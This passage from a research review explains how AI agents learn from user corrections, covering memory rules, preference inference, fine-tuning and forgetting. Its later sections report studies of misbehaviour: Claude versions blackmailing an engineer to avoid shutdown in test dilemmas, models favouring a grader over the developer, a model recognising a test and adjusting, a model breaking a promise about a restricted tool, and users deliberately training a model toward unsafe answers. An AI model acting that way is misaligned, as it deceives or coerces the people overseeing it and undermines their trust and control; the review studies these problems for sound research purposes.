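3. Retrieve it when a later task might leave such files behind.
4. Follow it during that task.

The agent may miss a correction at the first step, because people often phrase corrections as asides. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts". The agent may also extract rules that nobody gave it. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn conversations into memory cards, each with a condition and an action. The model found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of what it extracted was correct, so the rest of their system had to filter out the false cards. In a case from *Knowing the User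 Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user ignored the suggestion and asked when her passport expired, but the memory software recorded the suggestion as her preference. When she later wanted another audiobook, all four tested agents followed this "preference" without asking her.

A stored note can be applied outside the context it belongs to, as happened in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) when a preference from a personal session carried over into work. Retrieval gets harder as notes accumulate. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged a library from 47 rules to 497, the share of applicable rules that their system selected fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. Some developers avoid retrieval by keeping all the rules in one file that the agent reads every time. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral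 Rules* (2026) describes a company with more than 35 software services where every accepted review comment becomes a permanent rule in such a file. The agent can still break a rule it has read.

### Inferring a preference from edits

The idea of learning a written preference from corrections goes back to Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In their setting, called PRELUDE, a user asks for a text, the agent drafts it, and the user edits the draft before using it. The agent's cost is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that she has to insert, delete or replace. If $y_t$ is the draft in task $t$ and $y_t'$ the edited version, the agent tries to minimize the total

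$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y_t').$$

The setting assumes that the edits reflect a hidden preference that could be described in words. The preference may depend on the context. For example, a user might want an informal tone for her family and a formal one for her colleagues.

Their algorithm, CIPHER, keeps a list of earlier documents with a short description of the preference that applied to each. For every new document it does the following:

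1. It converts the document into a vector and finds the most similar earlier documents, usually five.
2. It asks the language model to merge the descriptions stored with them into one.
3. It writes a draft that follows the merged description.
4. If the user changes almost nothing, it stores the same description with the new document. Otherwise it asks the model which preference would explain the edits, and stores the answer.

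The last step handles small edits separately because a model given an almost unchanged draft tends to infer that the user has no preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents in each of two tasks, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages, a children's story for news articles, and questions and answers for film reviews. The agent wasn't given the document's type.

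| What the agent used | Tokens edited in summaries | Tokens edited in emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all documents, inferred from the first five | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, with the best settings for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The single preference made summaries worse than no learning did, probably because a user who wants bullet points first has to undo a summary written as a children's story.

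The researchers found that CIPHER's failures on summaries most often came from how it inferred preferences from edits. The model inferred that the user wanted something concise but missed that she wanted short sentences or a story told in the second person. Merging the retrieved notes made the descriptions vaguer still. If some notes specified a second-person narrative and others just a narrative, the merged version often left out the second person.

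Retrieval hardly worked for emails. About 26% of the retrieved emails were of the right kind, and choosing at random among the four kinds would have given 25%. Matching the context therefore can't explain much of the large reduction in editing on emails. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, point out features of the test that may explain it. The simulated user first decided whether a draft was acceptable, and if it was, she made no edits, even if the draft met only some of her preferences. Several preferences also overlapped or asked for what the model would have done anyway.

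The PROSE method tests a description of a user's preferences before storing it. The agent writes a draft under the description, compares it with a text that the user wrote herself, revises the description and tries again. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and drops any part that her earlier texts don't support. On a revised benchmark with a simulated user, PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER. Other work, including *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), uses the edits to change the model itself.

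### Having a rule and following it

A better description helps only if the agent acts on it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two months of one person's sessions with coding agents. They extracted 142 corrections from 32 transcripts of about a million tokens each. They turned 19 of these into new tasks, with 29 checks on whether the agent cleaned up, followed the agreed workflow or kept to a style. The task descriptions didn't mention the preferences. They built the agent's rules and memories from the other 123 corrections, then ran six models under five conditions.

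| What the agent received | Checks passed, on average |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

They call the problem an access–compliance gap. Even with every rule in its prompt, the agent failed 45% of the checks. Removing the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so the agent wasn't simply overlooking the relevant one among them. In typical failures, it acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, but didn't apply it in the final files. In others, it treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

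A note such as "the user prefers cleanup of debug artifacts" doesn't specify when the agent should look for them. The checked version of the rule specifies when it applies (the task may create files) and what to check (inspect the workspace for temporary files before finishing). The last condition in the table both reworded the rules and added the checks, so the diagnostic can't separate their effects. The percentages also depend on what this one person cared about.

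Agents show the same gap with rules that don't come from a user's corrections. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that restrict contributions written with AI. Without prompting, the agents opened the project's policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. When the researchers quoted the relevant rule, three of the four disclosed their use of AI more often, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 77%. But when the quoted rule prohibited the contribution altogether, three agents never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused in 10% of runs. A rule that adds a step seems much easier to follow than one that requires abandoning the task.

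### From a complaint to a check

To close this gap, Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, a software layer around an existing coding agent. It first checks the user's message alone for anything that might be a correction, and flags the message when in doubt. If a message is flagged, TellOnce uses the recent conversation to work out what words like "that" or "again" refer to. Every rule must have support in the user's own words, which keeps the agent's suggestions from being recorded as the user's preferences.

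The system next decides the rule's scope. "Refactor this file" is a request and "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary constraint, so neither creates a rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the project after a single mention. If the system can't determine what the user wants or where it applies, it stores nothing. In a test with 192 instructions, it correctly rejected all 48 that concerned only the current task and all 24 that didn't specify when they should apply. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become rules, but two judges agreed that it had captured the full meaning of only 105. Results depended on the underlying model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system rejected only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

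The system then compares a new rule with those it already has. It can revise an old rule, replace it or add an exception to it, but it deletes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. If a user who usually wants short answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored rule stays the same, but it changes if she writes "from now on".

The next step is to check whether the agent followed the rules. A few lines of code can check a word limit, but most rules require judgement, so a language model assesses them against written criteria. For example, a user might want the agent, in one project, to preserve comments that explain why a workaround exists, such as an old comment explaining that the program retries once because a legacy proxy closes idle connections.

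| What the agent does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Keeps the retry and rewords the explanation | Pass |
| Keeps the retry and deletes the explanation | Fail |
| Edits a file in another project | Not applicable |
| Edits the file when the checker has no copy of the old comment | Unknown |

Before using a check, the system generates between three and nine examples like these. A separate call to the model labels them without access to the expected answers. The check goes into use only if all the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. Many rules end up without a check. Of 31 correctly written rules in one test, 19 concerned things the software couldn't observe, and the system rightly declined to write checks for them. Only 8 of the other 12 ended up with a check that passed all its examples. A clear rule without a check remains in the prompt as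 advice.

During a later task, the system can check a proposed action before the agent takes it, a file after the agent writes it, and the reply before the user sees it. If it finds a violation, it blocks the action or asks for a revision, up to three times per request. The agent can appeal a judgement once, with evidence.

### Tests on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested the whole system on two benchmarks. In ClawArena, the agent answers questions and edits files in a workspace that changes over time. In the part of MemoryArena they used, it plans trips for groups of travellers. Three simulated users, each with a private list of preferences, conditions and exceptions, corrected the agent during the learning tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and gave it new tasks without corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable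 preference. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems.

| Agent and tasks | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules, as text only | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 73.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 81.5 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 88.1 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 36.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
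| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 32.7 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

The gap between having a rule and following it depends heavily on the task. In travel planning, well-written rules alone achieved nearly all of the reduction, and the checks removed at most another 2.7 points. In ClawArena, the checks removed about 15 points for every model.

Haiku did much worse than the other two agents in ClawArena, breaking a preference on more than two thirds of the questions even with the checks. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, extracted the rules and did the checking for all three, so the most likely explanation is that Haiku is worse at acting on rules and requests for revision. Its rules may also have differed, because the simulated users responded to what each agent did.

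Following the preferences didn't make the agents noticeably better or worse at the tasks themselves. On a separate set of coding tasks, where the feedback was about the quality of the work, not personal taste, lessons from 60 earlier tasks raised the first version's score by 1.8 points for Luna and 1.6 for Sol.

The simulated users are the main weakness of this evidence. To see how realistic they were, Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 790 moments from the histories of five researchers. It identified 95% of the moments when the researcher had made a correction, but recovered the preference behind the correction in only 67% of them. In the main tests, GPT-6 Luna simulated the users, scored the results and did TellOnce's checking. If it misreads a preference in the same way in each role, the scores will be too high. The other methods also didn't get the same amount of computation,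 and the tests hardly covered users who change their minds.

### What a repair adds to the record of a failure

TellOnce keeps only the user's requirement and discards most of the episode in which she made it. Zhang and Lin, whose comparison of failed and repaired work was described earlier, also tested shorter records of the same episodes. The versions before and after the repair share the same failure, so any difference in how much they help comes from the repair and how the record presents it. The study included 3,300 runs. The table shows the number of follow-up tasks completed out of 100, before and after the repair.

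| Record passed on | ThinkingBox | APEX, with files | APEX, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Full history | 23 → 67 | 42 → 41 | 45 → 45 |
| Written procedures and checks | 35 → 64 | 39 → 42 | 44 → 45 |
| A mixture of summary and detail | 28 → 60 | 41 → 45 | 48 → 40 |

On ThinkingBox, written procedures were nearly as useful as the full history. Repair improved the full history more, mainly because the unrepaired history did so much harm. The repair turned 46 failures into successes, but the agent would have succeeded in 22 of those cases with no record at all. On APEX, individual results changed in both directions even where the total stayed the same. With text only, repairing the full history led the agent to succeed on ten tasks it had previously failed and fail ten it had previously completed.

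The difference between the benchmarks seems to depend on what the agent learned from the repairs. Many ThinkingBox tasks require the agent to open a ticket before it acts and close it afterwards. Repairing the full history reduced violations of this procedure from 55 to 2. In one pair of tasks, the second customer's eligibility differed from the first's, so copying the earlier answer would have been wrong. An agent with the repaired procedures correctly rejected the second request and handled the ticket properly. Without them, the agent also rejected the request but created a ticket already marked as solved.

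On APEX, repairs often made a choice that was right only for the original task, like the discounting method described earlier. But a repair can also help by narrowing a choice. In another case, an agent with the unrepaired record combined 4,900 rows of product data, while one with the repaired record used the 2,500 that the new request specified. Zhang and Lin picked these cases by hand, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

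They also found a version of the access–compliance gap. Some agents received a short summary of the accepted work, and others received the same summary plus the actions that produced the work. In two ThinkingBox cases, the summary included an instruction to set the ticket's type to "task", but the agent followed it only when it also had the actions. Adding the actions raised the number of completed tasks from 56 to 67 on ThinkingBox, from 40 to 44 on APEX with files, and from 40 to 52 on APEX with text only. An example of how to follow a rule may therefore be worth storing with the rule, although the 52 tasks completed on text-only APEX are not clearly better than the 47 that agents completed with no record.

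A simulated user again gave the feedback and could see how the work differed from the hidden solution. The researchers ran each condition only once per task, and the evidence for the ThinkingBox gains weakens when they treat tasks of the same family as related.

### Rules and weight vectors

The robots in the previous section stored what they learned as a list of weights, which can't express "keep liquids away from the laptop" unless some attribute describes what the gripper is holding. A language-model agent can write that rule down, add an exception for cups with lids, and record the reason for the rule. If the recorded reason is that the owner worries about spills, the agent has grounds to keep soup away from the laptop as well, but not a book. Similarly, in the check on workaround comments, the agent could reword the comment freely because the rule required it to keep the explanation,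 not the exact words.

People can read and change a written rule, which helps when the rule is wrong. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that store a user's mistaken claims and rely on them later. When the user took a claim back in conversation, one agent's failure rate on related questions fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Having the agent edit the stored note reduced the rate to 30.3%.

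With weights, on the other hand, it is possible to calculate how far a correction will carry over. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-DLC*, let users accept an agent's choice or replace it with another. They store the result in at most 324 bytes, consisting mainly of counts of earlier choices and two vectors. Suppose the user replaces option $a$ with option $b$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the vectors that represent them. The agent adds $\tau\Delta$ to its stored vector, much like the perceptron described earlier, with $\tau$ just large enough to put $b$ clearly ahead, up to a cap. In a later choice between two options that differ by $\Delta'$, this shifts the comparison by

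$$\tau\,\Delta'^\top \Delta.$$

The correction has a large effect on choices between options that differ in the same way as the corrected ones, and no effect on choices between options that differ in an unrelated way. A formula gives the size of this effect, but nobody can write one for the effect of a sentence in a prompt.

These corrections had limited reach in practice. When users repeatedly chose among the same 15 film tags, the method predicted 44.8% of their choices, versus 39.4% without learning and 42.4% when the model reread the last four interactions. But in news recommendation, where the items changed every time, another method did better overall. Feng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with written rules.

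Written rules also lack the guarantees of the earlier sections. A guarantee would be possible if the agent had a fixed list of candidate rules, one of them correct. With a million candidates for a yes-or-no decision, an agent that always did what most of the remaining candidates required would make at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half of them. But a language-model agent has no such list. It makes up a rule after the correction, usually keeps only one reading of the correction, and may not follow the rule.

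Keeping only one reading also means that the agent has no measure of its uncertainty. If the owner pushes the coffee away from the laptop and the agent notes "no liquids near electronics", nothing in the note shows that "nothing above the laptop" would have fitted equally well. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, address this by keeping five written hypotheses about what a user wants, each with a weight. When the user picks one of several answers, the weight $w_k$ of hypothesis $h_k$ changes in proportion to how well it predicted the choice:

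$$w_k' \propto w_k\,P(\text{choice} \mid h_k).$$

For example, suppose the hypotheses "she wants short answers" and "she wants practical steps" start with equal weights. If she picks an answer with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. This is Bayes' rule with the same model of noisy choice the robots used, except that a language model estimates how much each answer would appeal to someone who fits the hypothesis.

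In records of 50 real users, the method predicted 61% of choices after the first 20 turns, while a running summary of at most ten bullet points predicted 54%. Skipping uninformative turns, about half of the total, improved the predictions considerably. But the method learns only from choices between answers and can't use spoken or written criticism. The weights only rank the five hypotheses against one another, and they always add up to 1, even if all five are wrong.

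## Training a model on corrections

An agent that keeps written rules has to find the right one and then follow it, and it often fails at the second step. Developers can instead train the model. Training changes the billions of numbers in its neural network to make the corrected behaviour more likely, even without a reminder in the prompt. But nobody can read what the network has learned the way they could read a rule, and the next round of training may undo it.

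### Three ways to learn from one edit

Suppose an agent drafts an email and the user edits it before sending. Developers can use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the edited email, which raises that email's probability. They can also treat the two versions as a preference pair and raise the probability of the edited one relative to the draft. Or they can use reinforcement learning to penalize the model for the amount of editing, so that it learns to write drafts that need less.

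The choice of training signal matters when the user stops editing early. Say she wants a friendly greeting, short sentences and no jargon, but has time to add only the greeting. A model that imitates her edited email learns to follow a friendly greeting with long sentences full of jargon. A model trained on the preference pair learns only that the greeting was an improvement. The size of her edit is misleading, because it suggests that the draft was nearly right.

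*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* analyzes when each method does better. It assumes that the user turns any draft into the best possible text with probability at least $\gamma$. Let $D$ be the distance between the texts the original model writes and the ideal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. After one round of editing, the distance is at most $(1-\gamma)D$. If $D$ is 0.5, a user with $\gamma = 0.8$ leaves a distance of at most 0.1, while one with $\gamma = 0.1$ may leave 0.45. A model that imitates the edits learns to write like the edited texts, so the bound on its error includes a term that depends on this remaining distance, which more data cannot remove.

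The bound for preference pairs has no such term, since even a half-finished edit improves the draft. However, the edits have to cover the kinds of text the model might write after training, and training needs more edits when this coverage is worse. Reinforcement learning does best when the editing cost is easy to predict and the original model already writes good drafts fairly often.

The researchers tested the first two methods on the summaries and emails that Gao and colleagues had used for CIPHER. Simulated users edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. A thorough user applied all her preferences in every edit, while a partial user applied a random selection of them, although both had the same ideal text. The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for a thorough user. The table shows how much she edited, as a fraction of the draft's length.

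| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference pairs together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

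As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, at least for summaries, where imitating partial edits achieved almost nothing. Preference pairs were better for emails, but on summaries with thorough edits they made the model worse than no training. Models trained on preference pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the repetitions before scoring.

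The last row is the method the researchers propose. It keeps all three trained models and picks one for each new document, much as a gambler might try out several slot machines. If a model has written $N$ of the first $t$ drafts at a total cost of $C$, the method picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}.$$

The second term favours models that have rarely been tried. This method didn't come first in any of the four settings. The researchers recommend it because its largest gap to the best method was 0.159, the smallest among the methods compared. But the largest gap for joint training was 0.161, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit seems to come simply from combining imitation with preferences. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning because it was difficult to implement.

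Even the jointly trained model, which had learned the styles, sometimes used the wrong one. It wrote questions and answers about an article for a reader who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and an ordinary summary for a reader who wanted questions and answers.

### Forgetting earlier corrections

In that experiment, all the edits were available before training began. In practice, corrections arrive over months, and a model trained only on the newest ones may lose what it learned from the older ones, because the same network stores both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The simplest remedy is to keep the old data and retrain on everything, but this takes a lot of compute and may be impossible if users want their data deleted.

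Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, proposed a cheaper method and describe themselves as the first to study how a model can keep learning preferences task by task. They build on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The usual measure of this movement is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. If $\pi_{t-1}$ is the model before task $t$, $r_t$ the reward in that task and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for moving away, the ideal new model has a known form:

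$$\pi_t^\star(y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\beta}.$$

Nobody can compute the exact probabilities, because that would require a sum over every possible answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare only the few answers that people have ranked.

1. For each prompt, the method converts the ranking into rewards. With $J$ answers, the one in place $j$ from the bottom gets $(2j - J - 1)/J$. Two answers therefore get −0.5 and 0.5.
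2. It multiplies the old model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the target probabilities.
3. It trains the model to match the targets.
4. It keeps a small share of the prompts in a store called a replay buffer, together with their targets. During later tasks, it penalizes the model for moving away from them.

Suppose a user prefers the second of two answers, but the old model gives it only 20% of their combined probability. With $\beta = 1$, the target probabilities of the first and second answers are in the ratio $0.8\,e^{-0.5}$ to $0.2\,e^{0.5}$, so the target for the preferred answer is about 40%. Once the model reaches 40%, training on the same example again has no further effect. Ordinary training on preference pairs has no such stopping point, because making the preferred answer still more likely relative to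 the other always reduces the error a little. Old examples that are used repeatedly can therefore end up with too much influence.

A fuller version of the work, *COPR* (2024), adjusts the penalty automatically. When a new task begins, the method measures how far the model is from its targets for each old task. The penalty for an old task then grows if the model moves further from those targets and shrinks if it moves closer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions, then to summarize posts and finally to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Other models scored the results from 0 to 1, and forgetting was the average drop from the model's best score on each of the first two tasks.

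| Training method | Average score after all three tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one task after another | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Imitation, protecting the numbers that mattered for earlier tasks | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| Preference pairs, with 5% of the old data | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| The full method, with 5% of the old data | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| The full method without the penalty | 0.700 | 0.054 |

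The penalty clearly matters, but the full method forgot at least as much as training on preference pairs did. Its final score was higher because it learned each task better. The forgetting measure also favors methods that learn little, because they have less to forget. Retraining on all the data did slightly better than the full method, with an average of 0.786. Increasing the share of stored data from 1% to 10% reduced forgetting from 0.041 to 0.019.

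The three tasks are also easy to tell apart. A request to summarize a post looks very different from half a film review, so it was always clear which task's corrections applied. A single user's corrections are often harder to separate.

### Why the source of the training text matters

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets much less if it learns from its own attempts. They trained language models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some models learned by imitating given answers, and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and is told only which are right. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation lost many of theirs.

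A robot that brings coffee illustrates the reason. Suppose it goes over the laptop in 60% of its attempts, around the left side in 30% and around the right side in 10%, and its owner accepts either detour. If the robot learns only from its successful attempts, it will go left 75% of the time and right 25%. If it imitates an owner who happens to demonstrate the right side every time, it will always go right. Both methods make the robot do what its owner wants, but imitation changes its behaviour much more. The KL divergence from the original behaviour is $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$ after learning from its own successes and $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$ after imitation.

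Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the changes that would make a model always succeed, keeping only its successes gives the smallest by this measure. Under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the same kind of solution. The paper's title refers to this tendency toward the nearest solution.

They then showed that the size of the change in a model's outputs predicts how much it forgets. In a small experiment, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same kind counted as a correct answer. They measured how much the network forgot how to recognize clothes. The KL divergence between its outputs and the original network's, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in its internal numbers explained between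 34% and 58%. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can therefore estimate how much a model is forgetting without any data from the old tasks.

Two further experiments suggest that the training data matter more than the algorithm. In one, the researchers trained a network by imitation on the correct labels closest to its existing outputs, and it forgot even less than a network trained with reinforcement learning. In the other, which used the science questions, methods that trained on the model's own answers preserved old abilities better than methods that trained on outside answers, with or without a penalty for wrong answers.

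Training on emails that users rewrote should cause more forgetting than training on their complaints about drafts, because the model wrote the drafts but not the rewrites. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test corrections from users, though. They also don't know why a model that changes more on the new task loses more of its old abilities, or whether this holds for the largest models. Their proof is about the divergence of the new model from the old one, but forgetting followed the divergence of the old model from the new one slightly more closely.

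### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., March 2026) uses complaints in this way. It builds on the observation that a model can often fix an answer after reading the user's reaction. Its method, SDPO, uses the model as its own teacher.

1. The model answers a request $x$ with a text $y$.
2. The user replies with a message $o$, such as a complaint or a new question.
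3. The model evaluates its old answer again, this time with the user's reply in the prompt, and computes how likely each word would now have been.
4. Training makes words more likely if the reply raised their probability and less likely if the reply lowered it.

For the $i$-th word or piece of a word, the signal is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that point. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or a no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only one word. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05. The signal is then $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3, and the model becomes less likely to add an explanation next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

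Kleine Buening and colleagues first trained models on 14,000 real conversations between users and other models. Qwen3-8B became slightly better at following instructions and did no worse on any of the main benchmarks. A smaller model improved more on a test of general helpfulness, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Training the smaller model to imitate the answers in the same conversations instead reduced its helpfulness score to 18.9%, partly because many of the answers came from older models and had displeased the users.

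Next, they had simulated users react to the model's own answers. For a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model did when its prompt fully described the user's preferences. Training may therefore help with the problem Zhou and colleagues found, where agents have a rule but don't follow it. When the user reversed her preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style too.

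The longest test introduced three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The researchers compared the model with its version from just before they introduced each preference. By the end of the test, the model still followed the first two preferences while it learned the third. This is encouraging, but the preferences concerned different aspects of an answer and never conflicted. As in the tests of TellOnce, one model (here Claude Haiku 4.5) both simulated the user and judged the results.

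SDPO can't distinguish a reasonable complaint from an attempt to make the model behave badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could gradually train the model to give misleading or unsafe answers. They show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the hidden reward of whoever is replying, even if that user is malicious.

### What carries over to new situations

A model that keeps a corrected behaviour can still fail to apply it to unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic had this problem when it corrected its own models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some versions of Claude had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such tests.

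Training the model to imitate about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. Training it on new transcripts, in which the AI behaved the same way but also explained its decision in terms of its values, reduced the rate to about 3%. With almost three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

However, training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked better. Training on these conversations achieved about the same result on the original tests with one 28th of the data, and the model also did best in a broader audit. The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered most. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to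 fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the tests | Broader audit |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 22% | Worse than with advice |
| Dilemmas like the test, good behaviour only | 15% | Not reported |
| Many such dilemmas, with reasons | About 1% | Worse than with advice |
| Advice to users, with reasons | About 1% | Best overall |

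Documents about Claude's values and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail and all these texts were more like ordinary reading than demonstrations of how to answer. In a separate experiment, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

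Giving a reason seems to help a model apply a lesson to new cases, as it does with written rules. But Kutasov and colleagues used data that a company had prepared carefully, and users' hasty complaints would rarely explain the reasons as well. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some training data work better than others, and that they tested mainly small and medium-sized models.

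A model's earlier training can determine how it interprets corrections. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them all the same examples of good behaviour. The models could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen. The examples were consistent with more than one objective, as corrections usually are, and the documents helped determine which one the model learned.

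Better training data hasn't solved the problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Learning to avoid corrections

A model can also learn a different objective. In a well-known experiment, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so collecting it and running to the right required the same behaviour. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. Any agent that learns from corrections could similarly learn to do whatever gets no correction, instead of learning the intended objective.

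Suppose the coffee robot's owner wants no liquids above her laptop, but the fastest route passes over it. The table compares a robot that has learned this objective with one that has learned only to avoid corrections and otherwise takes the fastest route.

| Situation | Robot with the intended objective | Robot that avoids corrections | The owner corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is watching and can see the laptop | Goes around | Goes around | Neither |
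| She is in another room | Goes around | Goes over | Neither |
| She has forgotten the laptop under a newspaper and is in a hurry | Goes around | Goes over | The robot that goes around |

In the first situation, the robots behave the same way. In the second, they behave differently, but the owner isn't there to see it. In the third, she does give a correction, but it counts against the robot with the right objective.

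The problem extends beyond this example. By definition, an agent that always predicts correctly what its owner will accept never receives a correction, whereas an agent that follows her real objective receives one whenever she misjudges the situation. Corrections can therefore rule out the intended objective but never the rival one. The protocol of Amin and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the person always judges the agent by her true objective, so whatever she accepts is good enough by that objective. Without this assumption, more varied supervised tasks don't necessarily help.

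In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this rival objective in language models. In their experiments, the corrector is usually a *grader*, an automatic program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

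Telling a model what the grader wants isn't a reliable test, because the model may recognize the test and adjust its behavior. GPT-5.5, for example, took a conflict between what the grader wanted and what the user wanted to be a test, and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented articles and other documents.

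They made two copies of each model. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards a certain style of code, $f$, while the developer prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the same study, define the grader gap as

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ if the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ if the developer wants } f.$$

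If one copy uses the style $f$ in 80% of its programs when the grader prefers it, and the other uses it in 30% when the developer prefers it, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the model used $f$ more often only because the documents mentioned it, both copies would do so and the effect would cancel. Because the two preferences conflict, the model also cannot satisfy both.

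Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while the models' preference between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

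They found a similar change in a test of honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then discovered that it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

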